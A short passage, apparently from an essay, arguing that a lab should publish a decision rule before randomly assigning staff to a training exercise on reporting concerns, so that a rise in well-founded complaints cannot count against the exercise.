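The lab's leaders would still decide whether to keep the exercise, and they might quietly drop it if it doubled the number of concerns, or give it to everyone if it only made people prouder of the company. They could guard against this by publishing a decision rule before the researchers assign staff at random. For example, after six months, the lab would keep the exercise if participants knew the reporting channels better than people who had heard the lecture, and drop it if participants were clearly more distressed or fatalistic. Under that rule, a rise in well-founded complaints couldn't count against the exercise.
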